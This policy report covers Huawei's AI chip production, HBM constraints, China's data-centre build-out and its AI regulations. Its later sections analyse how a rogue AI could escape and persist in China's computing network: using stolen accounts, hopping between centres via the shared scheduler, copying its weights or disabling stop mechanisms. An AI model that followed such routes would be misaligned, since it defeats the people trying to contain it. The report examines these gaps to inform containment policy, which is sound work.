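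High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacks of memory dies, with thousands of fine vertical wires running through each stack. On 2 December 2024 the US government announced controls on HBM sales to China and gave suppliers until 31 December to comply. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung sold 11.4 million stacks to China altogether and shipped 7 million of them that month. Other suppliers brought the total to about 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

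Epoch AI estimated how much of this stockpile Huawei had left for 2026. It assumed that Huawei got 80 percent of the stacks, that each stack held 16 gigabytes, and that packaging wasted a fifth of the memory.

- Bought: 13 million stacks × 80% × 16 GB ≈ 166 million GB
- Used by the end of 2025: (300,000 910Bs × 64 GB + 610,000 910Cs × 128 GB) ÷ 80% ≈ 122 million GB
- Left over: about 45 million GB, and 45 million × 80% ÷ 128 GB ≈ 280,000 more 910Cs

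Epoch AI then adds 150,000 chips, because HBM smuggled in during 2025 went into that year's chips and left more of the stockpile unused. This part of the estimate is shaky, as Epoch AI acknowledges. It assumes that two Samsung distributors' revenue above normal levels came from illicit HBM sales, and converts that revenue to gigabytes at $15 each. Patel and colleagues suspected the same two distributors but believed their sales to China had stopped during 2025.

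Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei will depend on smugglers and on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. By August 2026, CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, a fairly recent generation of HBM (The Information, *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*). Two months later, it was reportedly preparing to start production with only 20 to 30 percent of its output usable (Hess 2026, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*). In late November, no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei nevertheless ships chips with its own brand of HBM and doesn't name the manufacturer (Downing 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*).

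American controls cover HBM and some of the machines for making it, but the controls on machines have gaps too. Making HBM requires special machines to etch deep vertical holes for the wiring. The American company Lam Research can't freely sell its version to China, but Tokyo Electron of Japan can. CXMT had also stockpiled years' worth of tools by 2025.

Huawei has found a way to use less HBM. A language model first reads the whole prompt (prefill), which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes the answer (decode), which takes a lot of memory bandwidth. Huawei made a version of the 950 for each stage. The 950PR, for prefill, has 128 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, half the 910C's. The 950DT, for decode, has up to 144 gigabytes and a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second, a little more than an H100's. Tom's Hardware describes the memory in both as HBM that Huawei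 developed with CXMT. Epoch AI doubts this for the 950PR, because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory sitting too far from the logic dies for HBM. It thinks the memory is probably closer to LPDDR, the cheaper kind found in phones, which CXMT makes in quantity.

The 950PR can still write answers, only more slowly. Eight of them have enough memory to hold a one-terabyte model.

### Packaging and linking

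In the package, logic dies and memory sit side by side on a slab of silicon with dense wiring. A packaging failure wastes finished parts, and the loss grows with the number of parts in the package.

Packaging will matter more from now on. Huawei says that the Ascend 960 and then the 970, due in 2028, will each double their predecessor's performance. SMIC's next process should fit only about 20 percent more transistors into the same area, so most of the fourfold gain has to come from bigger dies or more dies per chip. China has large, experienced packaging companies, and they can buy most of the machines they need without a licence. Huawei also plans to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding, and expects this to give it the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. It already uses the technique in phone chips, but Epoch AI doesn't expect it in an Ascend chip before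 2030.

Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend chips in one fast network, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's standard rack. It draws nearly four times as much power as the Nvidia system. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which Huawei scheduled for the end of 2026, has 8,192 chips. Its 128 computing racks take up about 1,000 square metres, TahawulTech reports. Huawei has also announced "SuperClusters" of more than 500,000 and more than a million chips, according to RCR Wireless' *Huawei unveils new offering for AI infra at Shanghai event*.

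A SuperPoD has 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and 8 pods in the whole system. Neighbouring chips have short, direct links, but data crossing the system passes through several shared connections that can clog. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can send data to every other at full speed. A SuperPoD may therefore do very well when software can keep most data moving between neighbouring chips, and badly otherwise. Huawei hasn't published the figures outsiders would need to judge this. Chip supply is also a limit, since all the 950DTs in Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 would fill 39 SuperPoDs.

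CloudMatrix's network may also depend on Taiwan. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei uses shell companies to order the system's switches, as well as its own data-centre processors, from TSMC. If so, stricter checks on TSMC's customers could cut off that supply, and SMIC would have to use some of its capacity to make those parts.

### Epoch AI's count for 2026

Epoch AI based its forecast on memory supply, matching each source of memory to the chip that could use it. The last column below is Epoch AI's unit count multiplied by each chip's speed, which is about half that of an H100 for the 950 and three quarters for the 910C. The column's total is slightly under Epoch AI's 880,000 because of rounding.

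| Chip | Memory | Units | H100e, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled Korean HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 870,000 |

A third of the chips use foreign memory, and they account for more than 40 percent of the computing power. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, it would make about a million chips, with the combined computing power of 500,000 H100 equivalents.

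The total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends this year. It's harder to reconcile with Huawei's revenue forecast. According to Tom's Hardware, the company expected about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Spread over 1.5 million chips, that is $8,000 each, yet the much older 910B sold for around $16,000, and Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for a 950DT. The revenue and shipment figures may not conflict, because Huawei based its forecast on orders it had already received and has since raised prices. Still, the low implied price is a reason to treat 1.5 million as a high estimate.

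The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM also look optimistic if Downing is right that nobody in China was making HBM in volume in November. Customers still expect Huawei to find the memory somewhere. DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, which is half of Epoch AI's figure for the year's supply. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei recently raised the chip's price by 60 percent and blamed tight component supply.

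### From here to 2030

Epoch AI also projects how many AI chips Huawei could make if it used only Chinese HBM. It relies on SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT will devote to HBM, which rise from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumes that Huawei's share of that output falls from 75 to 65 percent as other Chinese chipmakers compete for it, and that a smaller company, XMC, adds about a tenth as much HBM as CXMT. Huawei's annual output would then rise from about 120,000 H100e in 2026 to about 1 million in 2028, about 1 percent of Nvidia's output that year, which would be nearly 100 million.

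Between 2026 and 2028, Nvidia's lead comes to depend less on how much memory it has and more on how much arithmetic it gets out of each gigabyte. In 2026 it has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, so it produces nearly 200 times as much computing power. By 2028 the memory advantage shrinks to 11 times, but the advantage in arithmetic per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so Nvidia still produces about 100 times as much. Extra memory alone therefore wouldn't be enough for Huawei to catch up. If it smuggled ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

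Huawei's output is equivalent to more H100s if we count memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic. By bandwidth, its output of chips using Chinese HBM rises from the equivalent of 0.3 million H100s in 2026 to 2.8 million in 2028. Bandwidth may be the better measure for inference.

The projection leaves out chips without HBM, such as the 950PR, which make up half of Huawei's units in 2026. Epoch AI sees no sign in Huawei's roadmap that it will make more of them, but the roadmap changed slightly in September, when Huawei said that one version of the 960 would again be for prefill. If that version also uses cheaper memory, output in 2027 and 2028 could be well above the HBM-only figures.

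Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 is much higher, at 12 to 18 million H100e in a single year. It assumes that China will process 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM, which is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, and that the Ascend 980 will be eight times as fast as the 950. Epoch AI calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Some forecasts put China at only 1.4 million memory wafers a month by then, which would reduce the result to roughly 8 to 13 million H100e. The high estimate of 18 million is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but about ten times all the AI computing power in mainland China at the start of 2026.

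### Why the forecasts seem so far apart

Published forecasts for 2026 range from 240,000 Ascend chips to more than 5 million, mostly because of their different assumptions about memory.

| Forecast | Ascends in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 240,000 | Chinese HBM only |
| Patel and colleagues | 250,000 to 300,000 | Chinese HBM only |
| McGuire, middle case | 1 million | Not modelled separately |
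| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | All sources |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million | Not modelled separately |
| Patel and colleagues | Over 5 million | As much HBM as Huawei could use |

Patel and colleagues are the most optimistic about wafers. They thought SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies a year with a single-digit percentage of its capacity, and tens of millions with all of it. But they expected Huawei to make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025, because they thought the foreign HBM would run out and LPDDR was unsuitable for leading models. Huawei used LPDDR anyway, which accounts for half of Epoch AI's higher total. The two forecasts nearly agree on Chinese HBM, but this isn't very strong evidence, since Epoch AI took its wafer figures for CXMT from SemiAnalysis.

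So the dispute over SMIC's capacity matters little while memory is scarce, but it would matter a great deal if memory became plentiful. In trade talks in 2025, Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but didn't ask for lithography machines. If Washington had agreed, and if Patel and colleagues are right about SMIC, Huawei could have made 5 million 910Cs in 2026, or almost 4 million H100e.

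Wafer supply could become the limit again by 2030. Epoch AI's optimistic case implies about 3 to 4.5 million Ascend 980s. If SMIC's transistors get only slightly denser, each 980 would need perhaps six times as much silicon as a 950, and making them all would take roughly 75,000 to 110,000 wafers a month at the yield assumed above. China's stated plans would cover that, but Nikkei's sources say it makes far fewer today.

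Estimates differ partly because they count different things. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* cites a September 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across all models. Each 910C contains two dies, so counting dies can make output look twice as large. For 2025, the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips, while Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis both put Huawei's output at about 800,000. Officials may have left out chips with Taiwanese dies, though Patel and colleagues think the official figure is wrong.

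### What Huawei says

Huawei moved its chip schedule forward at its annual conference in Shanghai in September 2026. The 960DT, for training and decode, is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and the prefill version is due in the third quarter, according to Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026). Epoch AI had expected Nvidia's best chip to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, but it used the 950 for that comparison. Nvidia's chip would be a little under nine times as fast as a 960 that is twice as fast as the 950.

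An earlier launch doesn't give Huawei any more memory, and the company admitted at the conference that it couldn't keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, also says that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. The claim is plausible, though Huawei concedes that Nvidia's share is hard to measure, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Huawei's expected $12 billion for the year averages $3 billion a quarter, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October, after selling almost nothing there earlier in the year. The claim is compatible with Epoch AI's forecast, because Huawei can lead a market that Nvidia has mostly left and still make less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Analysts told the Associated Press that Chinese companies still often train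 their models on American chips, according to ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026).

### The other Chinese makers

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the AI computing power that Chinese chip companies produce. If that share holds in 2026, the other companies, such as Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu's Kunlunxin, will add about 220,000 H100 equivalents, more than the 204,000 they shipped in all previous years combined.

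The smaller chipmakers have a larger share of the market than of the computing power, because most of their chips are much weaker than an Ascend. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports TrendForce's forecast for China's AI server market in 2026. TrendForce expects chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves to take 23 percent, chip suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon 56 percent, and foreign companies 21 percent, down from 34 percent in 2025. The smaller makers also need HBM, and under Epoch AI's assumptions they would get about a third of CXMT's output by 2028. That could support up to half a million H100e a year if their chips used memory as efficiently as Huawei's.

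### What a small output adds

Huawei and the smaller makers would add about 1.1 million H100e in 2026 to the stock of about 1.8 million already in China, an increase of 60 percent. Nearly all of the new chips will probably stay in China. Huawei can't meet demand at home and plans hardly any exports, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026), although the company has looked into selling in Malaysia and Egypt.

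Foreign controls on lithography machines and HBM limit how many of these chips China can make, but have no effect on a chip once it leaves the factory. The US government says that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world may break its rules, but it cannot enforce that inside China, where companies need no foreign licence to buy the chips or rent them out. Tighter controls would reduce production without stopping it. If Huawei had lost all its foreign memory in 2026, it could still have added about 500,000 H100e, more than a quarter of what China had at the start of the year.

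## Who builds and runs China's AI data centres?

Large internet companies, three state-owned telecom carriers, local governments and many smaller firms run AI data centres in China. No public breakdown shows how many chips each holds, and Epoch AI counts all Chinese buyers as one category. Since 2022 the central government has tried to steer where they build. Since 2025 it has also been linking their centres into a national network, so that officials can see the machines and customers can rent them from anywhere.

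Chinese officials now report AI capacity in petaflops of 16-bit arithmetic, and one petaflops is roughly the computing power of one H100. The national total was 2.185 million petaflops in June 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026).

### The owners

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance probably have the largest private stocks of AI chips, and they use much of the capacity themselves. They used their Nvidia H20s mainly for internal projects, such as training Tencent's models, and offered few to cloud customers, according to TechIntelPro's summary of work by Omdia, a market research firm. Baidu and Huawei also run large cloud services.

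Some AI developers have their own sites. Z.ai has reportedly completed a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips (Hsiao 2026, *China's Z.ai reportedly powers up 1GW data center*). A gigawatt could power well over half a million chips, more than a third of what Huawei is expected to make this year, so it is probably the site's power supply rather than a measure of the chips installed so far.

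More is known about the state carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, because they publish accounts. China Mobile had 112,700 petaflops in mid-2026, about 5 percent of the national total, with over 90 percent in use, according to Zhang's *中国移动上半年营运收入同比下降1.1%*. Its public cloud recently entered the country's top three by revenue. The carriers are moving money from phone networks to computing. China Unicom put 37 percent of its 24.1 billion yuan of investment in the first half of 2026 into computing, and China Mobile's investment in its computing network rose by 71 percent, according to Eastmoney's *三大运营商上半年通信业务承压 资本开支向算力倾斜* (2026).

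The company that owns a data centre may not own the chips inside. China Mobile earned 19 billion yuan from data centres in those six months and only 5.3 billion from AI computing services. It has also signed contracts for more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centres, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). That is dozens of times what its own AI chips would need, so much of the space is probably for other companies' machines. In buildings like these, China Mobile controls the power and the network connection, while the tenant decides what the chips run. Specialist landlords such as GDS and Vnet are in a similar position.

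Local governments attract data centres with subsidies and sometimes build their own. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has 125,000 petaflops of computing capacity, 96 percent of it for AI, according to Lian (2026). The figure covers every operator in the city, so some of it may also be counted in the carriers' totals. Hohhot spends 128 million yuan a year to support the industry, including 50 million on vouchers that customers can use to rent computing power, and has set up a 3-billion-yuan investment fund. Towns and counties also compete for data centres, and their success in winning projects that some major cities wanted has raised concerns about overbuilding (Chen (2026), in *Backlash vs boom*).

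State funding makes it hard to separate public centres from private ones. AI data centres in China have received over $100 billion in state funding since 2021, and most data centres in the country have received some, according to *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters report published by Free Malaysia Today.

The smaller private operators are the hardest to count. In 2025 Chinese firms planned to put more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in some three dozen data centres in the country's western deserts, according to Quartz. That averages about 3,000 chips per site. Other suppliers work on an even smaller scale. One sells shipping containers fitted with Chinese AI chips, which buyers can combine into clusters of a thousand chips, according to *全国一体化算力统筹迈出新步伐* (Shao, 2026). The company says demand for small and medium-sized clusters is surging in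 industries such as finance and energy, and that new data centres take too long to build to meet it.

### The state programmes

The government launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing" in 2022 to move computing work from the crowded east to regions with cheap power and land. It designated eight national hubs and ten data-centre clusters. In Inner Mongolia, for example, renewable electricity costs about 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour, outside air can cool the machines for nearly ten months of the year, and data reaches Beijing within 5 milliseconds. By mid-2026, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had set up there and invested more than 200 billion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). China had also built more than 70 high-capacity data links between hubs and other important regions.

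Some of the western sites are very large. The first phase of one project in Qingyang, a city in Gansu province, will have more than 8,800 racks and 108,000 petaflops of computing power when it is finished, according to Xinhua's *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026). That is almost as much computing power as China Mobile has in total.

The 2023 *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, issued by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and other agencies, set a national target of 300 EFLOPS of computing capacity by 2025, 35 percent of it for AI. Huanqiu's *互联互通推动算力随需获取* reports that China had 280 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, including 90 for AI. These figures are not comparable with newer ones. The growth rate that officials gave in 2026 implies about 790 EFLOPS of AI capacity in June 2025, and China can't have added 700 in six months. The ministry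 probably used 32-bit arithmetic for the earlier count, which gives much lower numbers for the same chips.

MIIT followed in 2025 with a plan to connect the centres, the *算力互联互通行动计划* (Action Plan for Computing Power Interconnection). Its targets were common standards and links between the "public" capacity of the leading computing companies by 2026, and the connection of nearly all public capacity in the country by 2028. "Public" seems to mean capacity that outsiders can rent, whoever owns it, so a company's internal training cluster could stay unconnected.

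The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 made the national computing network a priority, and in April 2026 the Communist Party's Politburo put it on a list of six essential networks, alongside water and electricity. In June, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* described a draft plan from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the state planning agency) and other bodies. The plan would cost about 2 trillion yuan over five years, mostly from government debt and state funds. China Mobile, China Telecom and other state firms would run most of the new centres, and the scattered sites would be connected by 2028. Bloomberg's sources said the details could still change, and it was unclear how the network would work with private companies' hubs.

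Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had already projected 2 trillion yuan of investment when the NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration issued guidelines for data infrastructure in January 2025. This comes to around $60 billion a year, far less than the $760 billion that the largest American cloud companies expected to invest in 2026, but it leaves out spending by Alibaba, Tencent and other private firms.

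In September 2026 MIIT set a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing by the end of 2030, four and a half times the June total. Meeting it requires growth of about 40 percent a year, far below the 177 percent officials reported for the year to June. The ministry either chose a target it could easily beat or expects growth to slow sharply.

### The domestic-chip rule

In late 2025 two unnamed people told Reuters that the government had ordered new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. Regulators would decide case by case on projects further along. One private company had already suspended a state-funded project in the north-west that was to use Nvidia chips.

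The sources didn't identify the agency behind the order, and it was unclear whether the rule applied nationwide or only in certain provinces. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, lists the rule as in force with no end date. The entry only weakly confirms the rule, because it describes the ban as "reportedly" ordered and dates from the same day as the Reuters story.

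Later evidence suggests that the policy exists but allows exceptions. The draft Bloomberg described would require Chinese suppliers for at least 80 percent of the technology, including AI chips, so state planners seem willing to allow some foreign equipment. In May 2026 nine types of Chinese AI chip passed a government security review, which makes it easier to use them in sensitive sectors. The government has also let some private companies import H200s. The rule therefore seems to apply only to state-backed construction, but so many centres have received state money that it could apply widely. It covers new projects, so older centres can keep their Nvidia chips.

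### How much capacity is idle?

Local governments and companies built many centres separately, with different chips and software, and some struggled to find customers. MIIT named low utilisation and a mismatch between supply and demand as problems to solve when it explained its interconnection plan in *提升我国公共算力使用效率和服务水平* (2025). *算力互联网体系架构研究报告* (January 2026), from CAICT, a state research academy under MIIT, still described computing power that customers couldn't find, move work to or use well.

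Machines appear to have become much busier since then. Besides China Mobile's figure of over 90 percent, the head of a computing centre run by Weiqiao Guoke says its utilisation is close to 100 percent. The national supercomputing internet links computing centres and has a main site in Zhengzhou with tens of thousands of Chinese accelerators. The network has reportedly gone from under 50 percent utilisation to full load. An executive at Sugon, a Chinese server company involved in the site, credits better scheduling, including moving work between centres and away from peak hours. Demand has also grown, with Chinese AI services processing over 140 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day in March 2026, more than a thousand times as many as two years earlier.

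Operators reported all these figures about their own centres, and those with half-empty centres have little reason to publish theirs. The figures also measure different things, since a chip can be rented out without being used much. Without a national utilisation rate, we can say only that the well-run centres have filled up. Official descriptions of the sector have changed less. In October 2026 Shao still listed scattered sites, unclear inventories and slow monitoring among its problems.

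Full data centres make a rogue AI somewhat easier to contain than empty ones do. An operator with a waiting list can turn away a suspicious customer and still fill its machines, and it has fewer idle machines on which extra work might go unnoticed.

### How the interconnection scheme works

The scheme has one national node, which issues identification codes, and regional and industry nodes below it. By June 2026 the government had approved 17 regional nodes. MIIT's plan and local notices describe roughly this process.

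1. An operator applies to join a platform. When Shanghai invited suppliers in 2026, it asked them to connect their systems, report the type and size of their capacity, and normally commit to at least a year (Shanghai Data Bureau's *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026)).
2. The national node gives the capacity a unique code, without which it can't enter the network or the market, according to Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于组织开展国家算力互联互通行业节点建设的通知* (2026). The code records the owner, industry, location, type of machine and specifications.
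3. The platform monitors whether the machines are running and available, and how well they perform.
4. A customer asks for computing power. The platform searches the registered machines, finds a network route to suitable ones and arranges the rental, which may be priced by the "card-hour", or one chip for one hour.
5. The centres use common software interfaces, so the customer can move the job to another centre without rebuilding it.

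MIIT's stated goal is a single access point to all the computing power in the network. It also wants to train one model across clusters with different kinds of chips, up to 100,000 chips in all.

Much of this is still under construction, and more than one agency is building it. MIIT runs the China Computing Platform. By August 2025 it had connected 10 provincial-level platforms, and a year later it was extending to all 31. Its marketplace has more than 10,000 business users, 200 providers and 2,000 products. The National Data Administration has a separate platform for monitoring and scheduling, which is still officially a trial. More than 20 organisations that schedule computing work joined it in August 2026, according to Yicai's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). Cities also have their own platforms. Chongqing aims to be able to schedule 100,000 petaflops by 2027, partly by sharing capacity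 with Xinjiang (Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026)).

### What a central register and a shared scheduler do to control

A register would save time in an emergency. If Chinese officials learned that a rogue AI was running on rented machines in Gansu, they could use the code to look up the machines' operator and location. They could also search the register for every other site with the same kind of chip.

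The register has large gaps, though. The National Data Administration's platform monitored 1.45 million petaflops in August 2026, about two thirds of the national total for June. The rest is equivalent to more than 700,000 H100s, and smuggled chips that officials never counted would add to that. *工业和信息化部:全面开展算力态势感知自动化监测工作* (Wang and Sun, 2026) reports that MIIT ordered automated monitoring to cover all 31 provincial-level regions and "key" computing companies by the end of 2026. In September, MIIT announced that it had achieved coordinated nationwide monitoring. But a province can be connected without every small centre in it reporting, and a company that isn't "key" may escape the order.

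The ministry's monitoring plan covers the machines' status, performance, quality and security, but doesn't mention checking what a customer's program does. Officials could therefore mistake a rogue AI that paid its bills for an ordinary customer with heavy computing needs.

The scheduler could give a rogue AI access to machines at many sites through one account, and the common interfaces would make it easier to move between them. If one centre evicted it, it could start again at another, perhaps within minutes. MIIT's plan calls for backup systems that keep the network running when part of it fails, and for emergency plans and drills to keep the service stable. It has no procedure for stopping one customer's jobs at every site.

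Shared accounts could also make an AI easier to stop. If every centre recognised the same customer identity, officials could block that identity everywhere at once, whereas today they might have to call hundreds of operators. An AI that could switch between dozens of stolen accounts would be harder to block, and one that broke into the scheduler itself might be able to assign itself machines. MIIT wants the carriers' networks to support a national security platform that would detect such attacks.

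Who can open an account therefore matters a great deal. Shanghai required organisations applying to rent computing power as partners to be legally established in the city, have a clear use for the computing power and not be on government blacklists. Those checks would stop a customer with no legal existence, but not one using a real company's credentials. Some customers are outside China. Xinhua reports that more foreign developers are training models on Chinese machines, and that Chinese companies have begun to sell AI services abroad by the token.

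For now, an AI with a stolen account could probably reach only the centres connected to that platform. The internal clusters of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance may never join the shared market, so an AI would have to get into those separately.

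## What do China's own rules require of AI developers and data centres?

Under Chinese law, companies must register public AI services with the regulator, check the identity of anyone who rents a server, and report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. They don't have to tell anyone about a large training run, and no law requires them to test whether a model could escape. Chinese officials have written about AI escaping human control every year since 2024, but mostly in documents that are not legally binding.

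In *AI Policy in China*, a talk on research by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, Ng sorts the country's AI policy into layers, from binding regulations down to voluntary standards. Five of the binding rules matter most for containing a rogue AI.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Companies offering AI services to the public in mainland China | Launching a service that could sway public opinion | CAC, with other agencies |
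| Cybersecurity Law (2017, amended 2025) | Anyone who owns or runs a network | Running the network | CAC, MIIT and the police |
| Anti-fraud law (2022) | Internet access, hosting and cloud companies, among others | Signing up a customer | The police and MIIT, among others |
| Incident reporting measures (2025) | Anyone who owns or runs a network | An incident above set thresholds | CAC, with the police for critical infrastructure |
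| Export registration (October 2026) | Companies exporting listed AI technology | Selling or licensing it abroad | Ministry of Commerce |

### Public AI services

CAC and six other agencies issued the generative AI measures in July 2023. Any company that offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China has to follow them. The company must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with CAC if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers nearly every chatbot. An app built on a model that has already completed both steps needs only a lighter registration.

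The assessment is mostly about content. Its national standard lists 31 kinds of risk, including calls to subvert the state, discrimination and leaks of trade secrets. None involves a model that copies itself or resists being switched off. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, likewise describes the country's first national AI security standards as covering current harms.

CAC can inspect a provider and make it explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works. If the provider won't fix a violation, CAC can order it to suspend the service.

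The measures don't apply to companies, universities and research institutes that build or use generative AI without offering it to the public. Without filing anything, an internet company could train a new model, give it to thousands of employees and let it write code on the company's own servers. Developers test their newest models before release, so the exemption covers the period when the fewest outsiders know what a model can do. Publishing a model's weights without running a service seems to be exempt too, since the measures regulate services.

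### Networks, with or without AI

A company that keeps its model in-house still has to obey the Cybersecurity Law, because the law's term "network operator" covers anyone who owns or manages a network, including the owner of an internal training cluster or a commercial data centre. Operators have to protect each system to a standard that depends on its importance, keep network logs for at least six months, prepare an emergency plan, and give the police and state security agencies technical help when asked. The logs could be very useful after an escape, because investigators would need to know which other machines the AI had contacted.

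An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added the law's first mention of AI. It commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, and to strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. AI Safety in China considers this mainly a policy signal, with no new binding obligations for AI developers. The amendment also raised the top fine for the most damaging security failures to 10 million yuan, which is a significant sum for a small data centre but not for Alibaba.

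China has no general AI law, and the legislative plans for 2025 kept one on the agenda without giving it priority. Legal scholars keep writing drafts, including an updated one that AI Safety in China covered in 2025 and others it reported on in October 2026. In the best-known draft, a team led from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposes a "negative list" of riskier kinds of AI, which companies would need a permit to develop as well as to sell. That would close the in-house gap for anything on the list. But scholars' drafts aren't bills, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* finds that many of these academic debates seem to have little influence on policy.

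### Who is renting the machines

China has a know-your-customer rule for computing power, though legislators wrote it to stop phone and internet scams. The anti-fraud law, in force since December 2022, requires companies to get a customer's real identity before providing many services, including cloud services, server hosting and the rental of server space, and to refuse customers who won't give it. The rule therefore covers data centres that house customers' own chips as well as cloud companies that rent out chips. A company that breaks it can be fined up to 5 million yuan and ordered to suspend business.

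China requires cloud companies to verify the identity of all their customers. An individual typically proves identity with a national ID card, and a company with its business licence. Companies were already used to such checks, because the Cybersecurity Law had required real names for internet access and messaging since 2017. The US Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule in January 2024, which would have made American cloud companies verify their foreign customers.

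The operator has to know who the customer is, but not what the customer intends to run. Providers must check accounts again if they show signs of fraud, but a rogue AI's account might not show any. Like Shanghai's checks on applicants, the rule offers little protection against an AI using a login stolen from a real company.

### Reporting an incident

CAC's incident reporting measures took effect in November 2025. An ordinary network operator has up to four hours to report a "relatively major" incident to the provincial CAC office. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour and must also tell the police.

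An incident is relatively major if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan. These thresholds suit data leaks and ransomware better than a model secretly using somebody's chips. If a rogue AI used sixteen accelerators that would otherwise rent for 15 yuan an hour each, the operator would lose 240 yuan an hour, and the loss would take more than two years to reach 5 million yuan. An escaped AI would surely qualify under the catch-all category for serious threats to national security or social order. But the operator would have to recognise the intruder as an escaped AI, and most would probably assume an account had been hacked.

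TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, tried to fill part of this gap on 22 September 2025 with practice guidelines for AI emergencies. The guidelines explain how to classify and grade AI security incidents and how to respond to each grade. They're voluntary, though, and AI Safety in China notes that they don't explicitly address risks from the most advanced models. A company following them would be better prepared for a chatbot that produced banned content than for one that had escaped from the company's servers.

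### Three versions of one framework

Loss of control does get serious attention in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 writes under CAC's guidance and updates every September. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body. CAC hasn't hurried to issue more binding rules since its measures on generative AI, and Geopolitechs argues that CAC keeps its influence through these yearly updates instead.

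TC260 released the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024 to put China's Global AI Governance Initiative into practice, according to SESEC's English edition (2024). It was China's first such framework, and AI Safety in China remarked on how much of it dealt with frontier risks. The framework lists as a possible future risk an AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, seeks power and tries to take control from humans. People who study rogue AI in the West worry about a similar scenario.

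Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. Lin (2025) reports in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* that research organisations and leading companies helped to write it. TC260 kept the warning about AI that gathers resources and copies itself. For extreme situations, it proposed "circuit breakers", which automatically stop a system that crosses a preset limit, and "one-click control", which lets a person stop the system immediately.

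Both depend on the operator still controlling the machine. If a model copies its weights to a stranger's server, the developer's stop button won't work on the copy. The new host would need its own button and a reason to press it. An AI that could edit the software around it might also disable the developer's button before copying itself.

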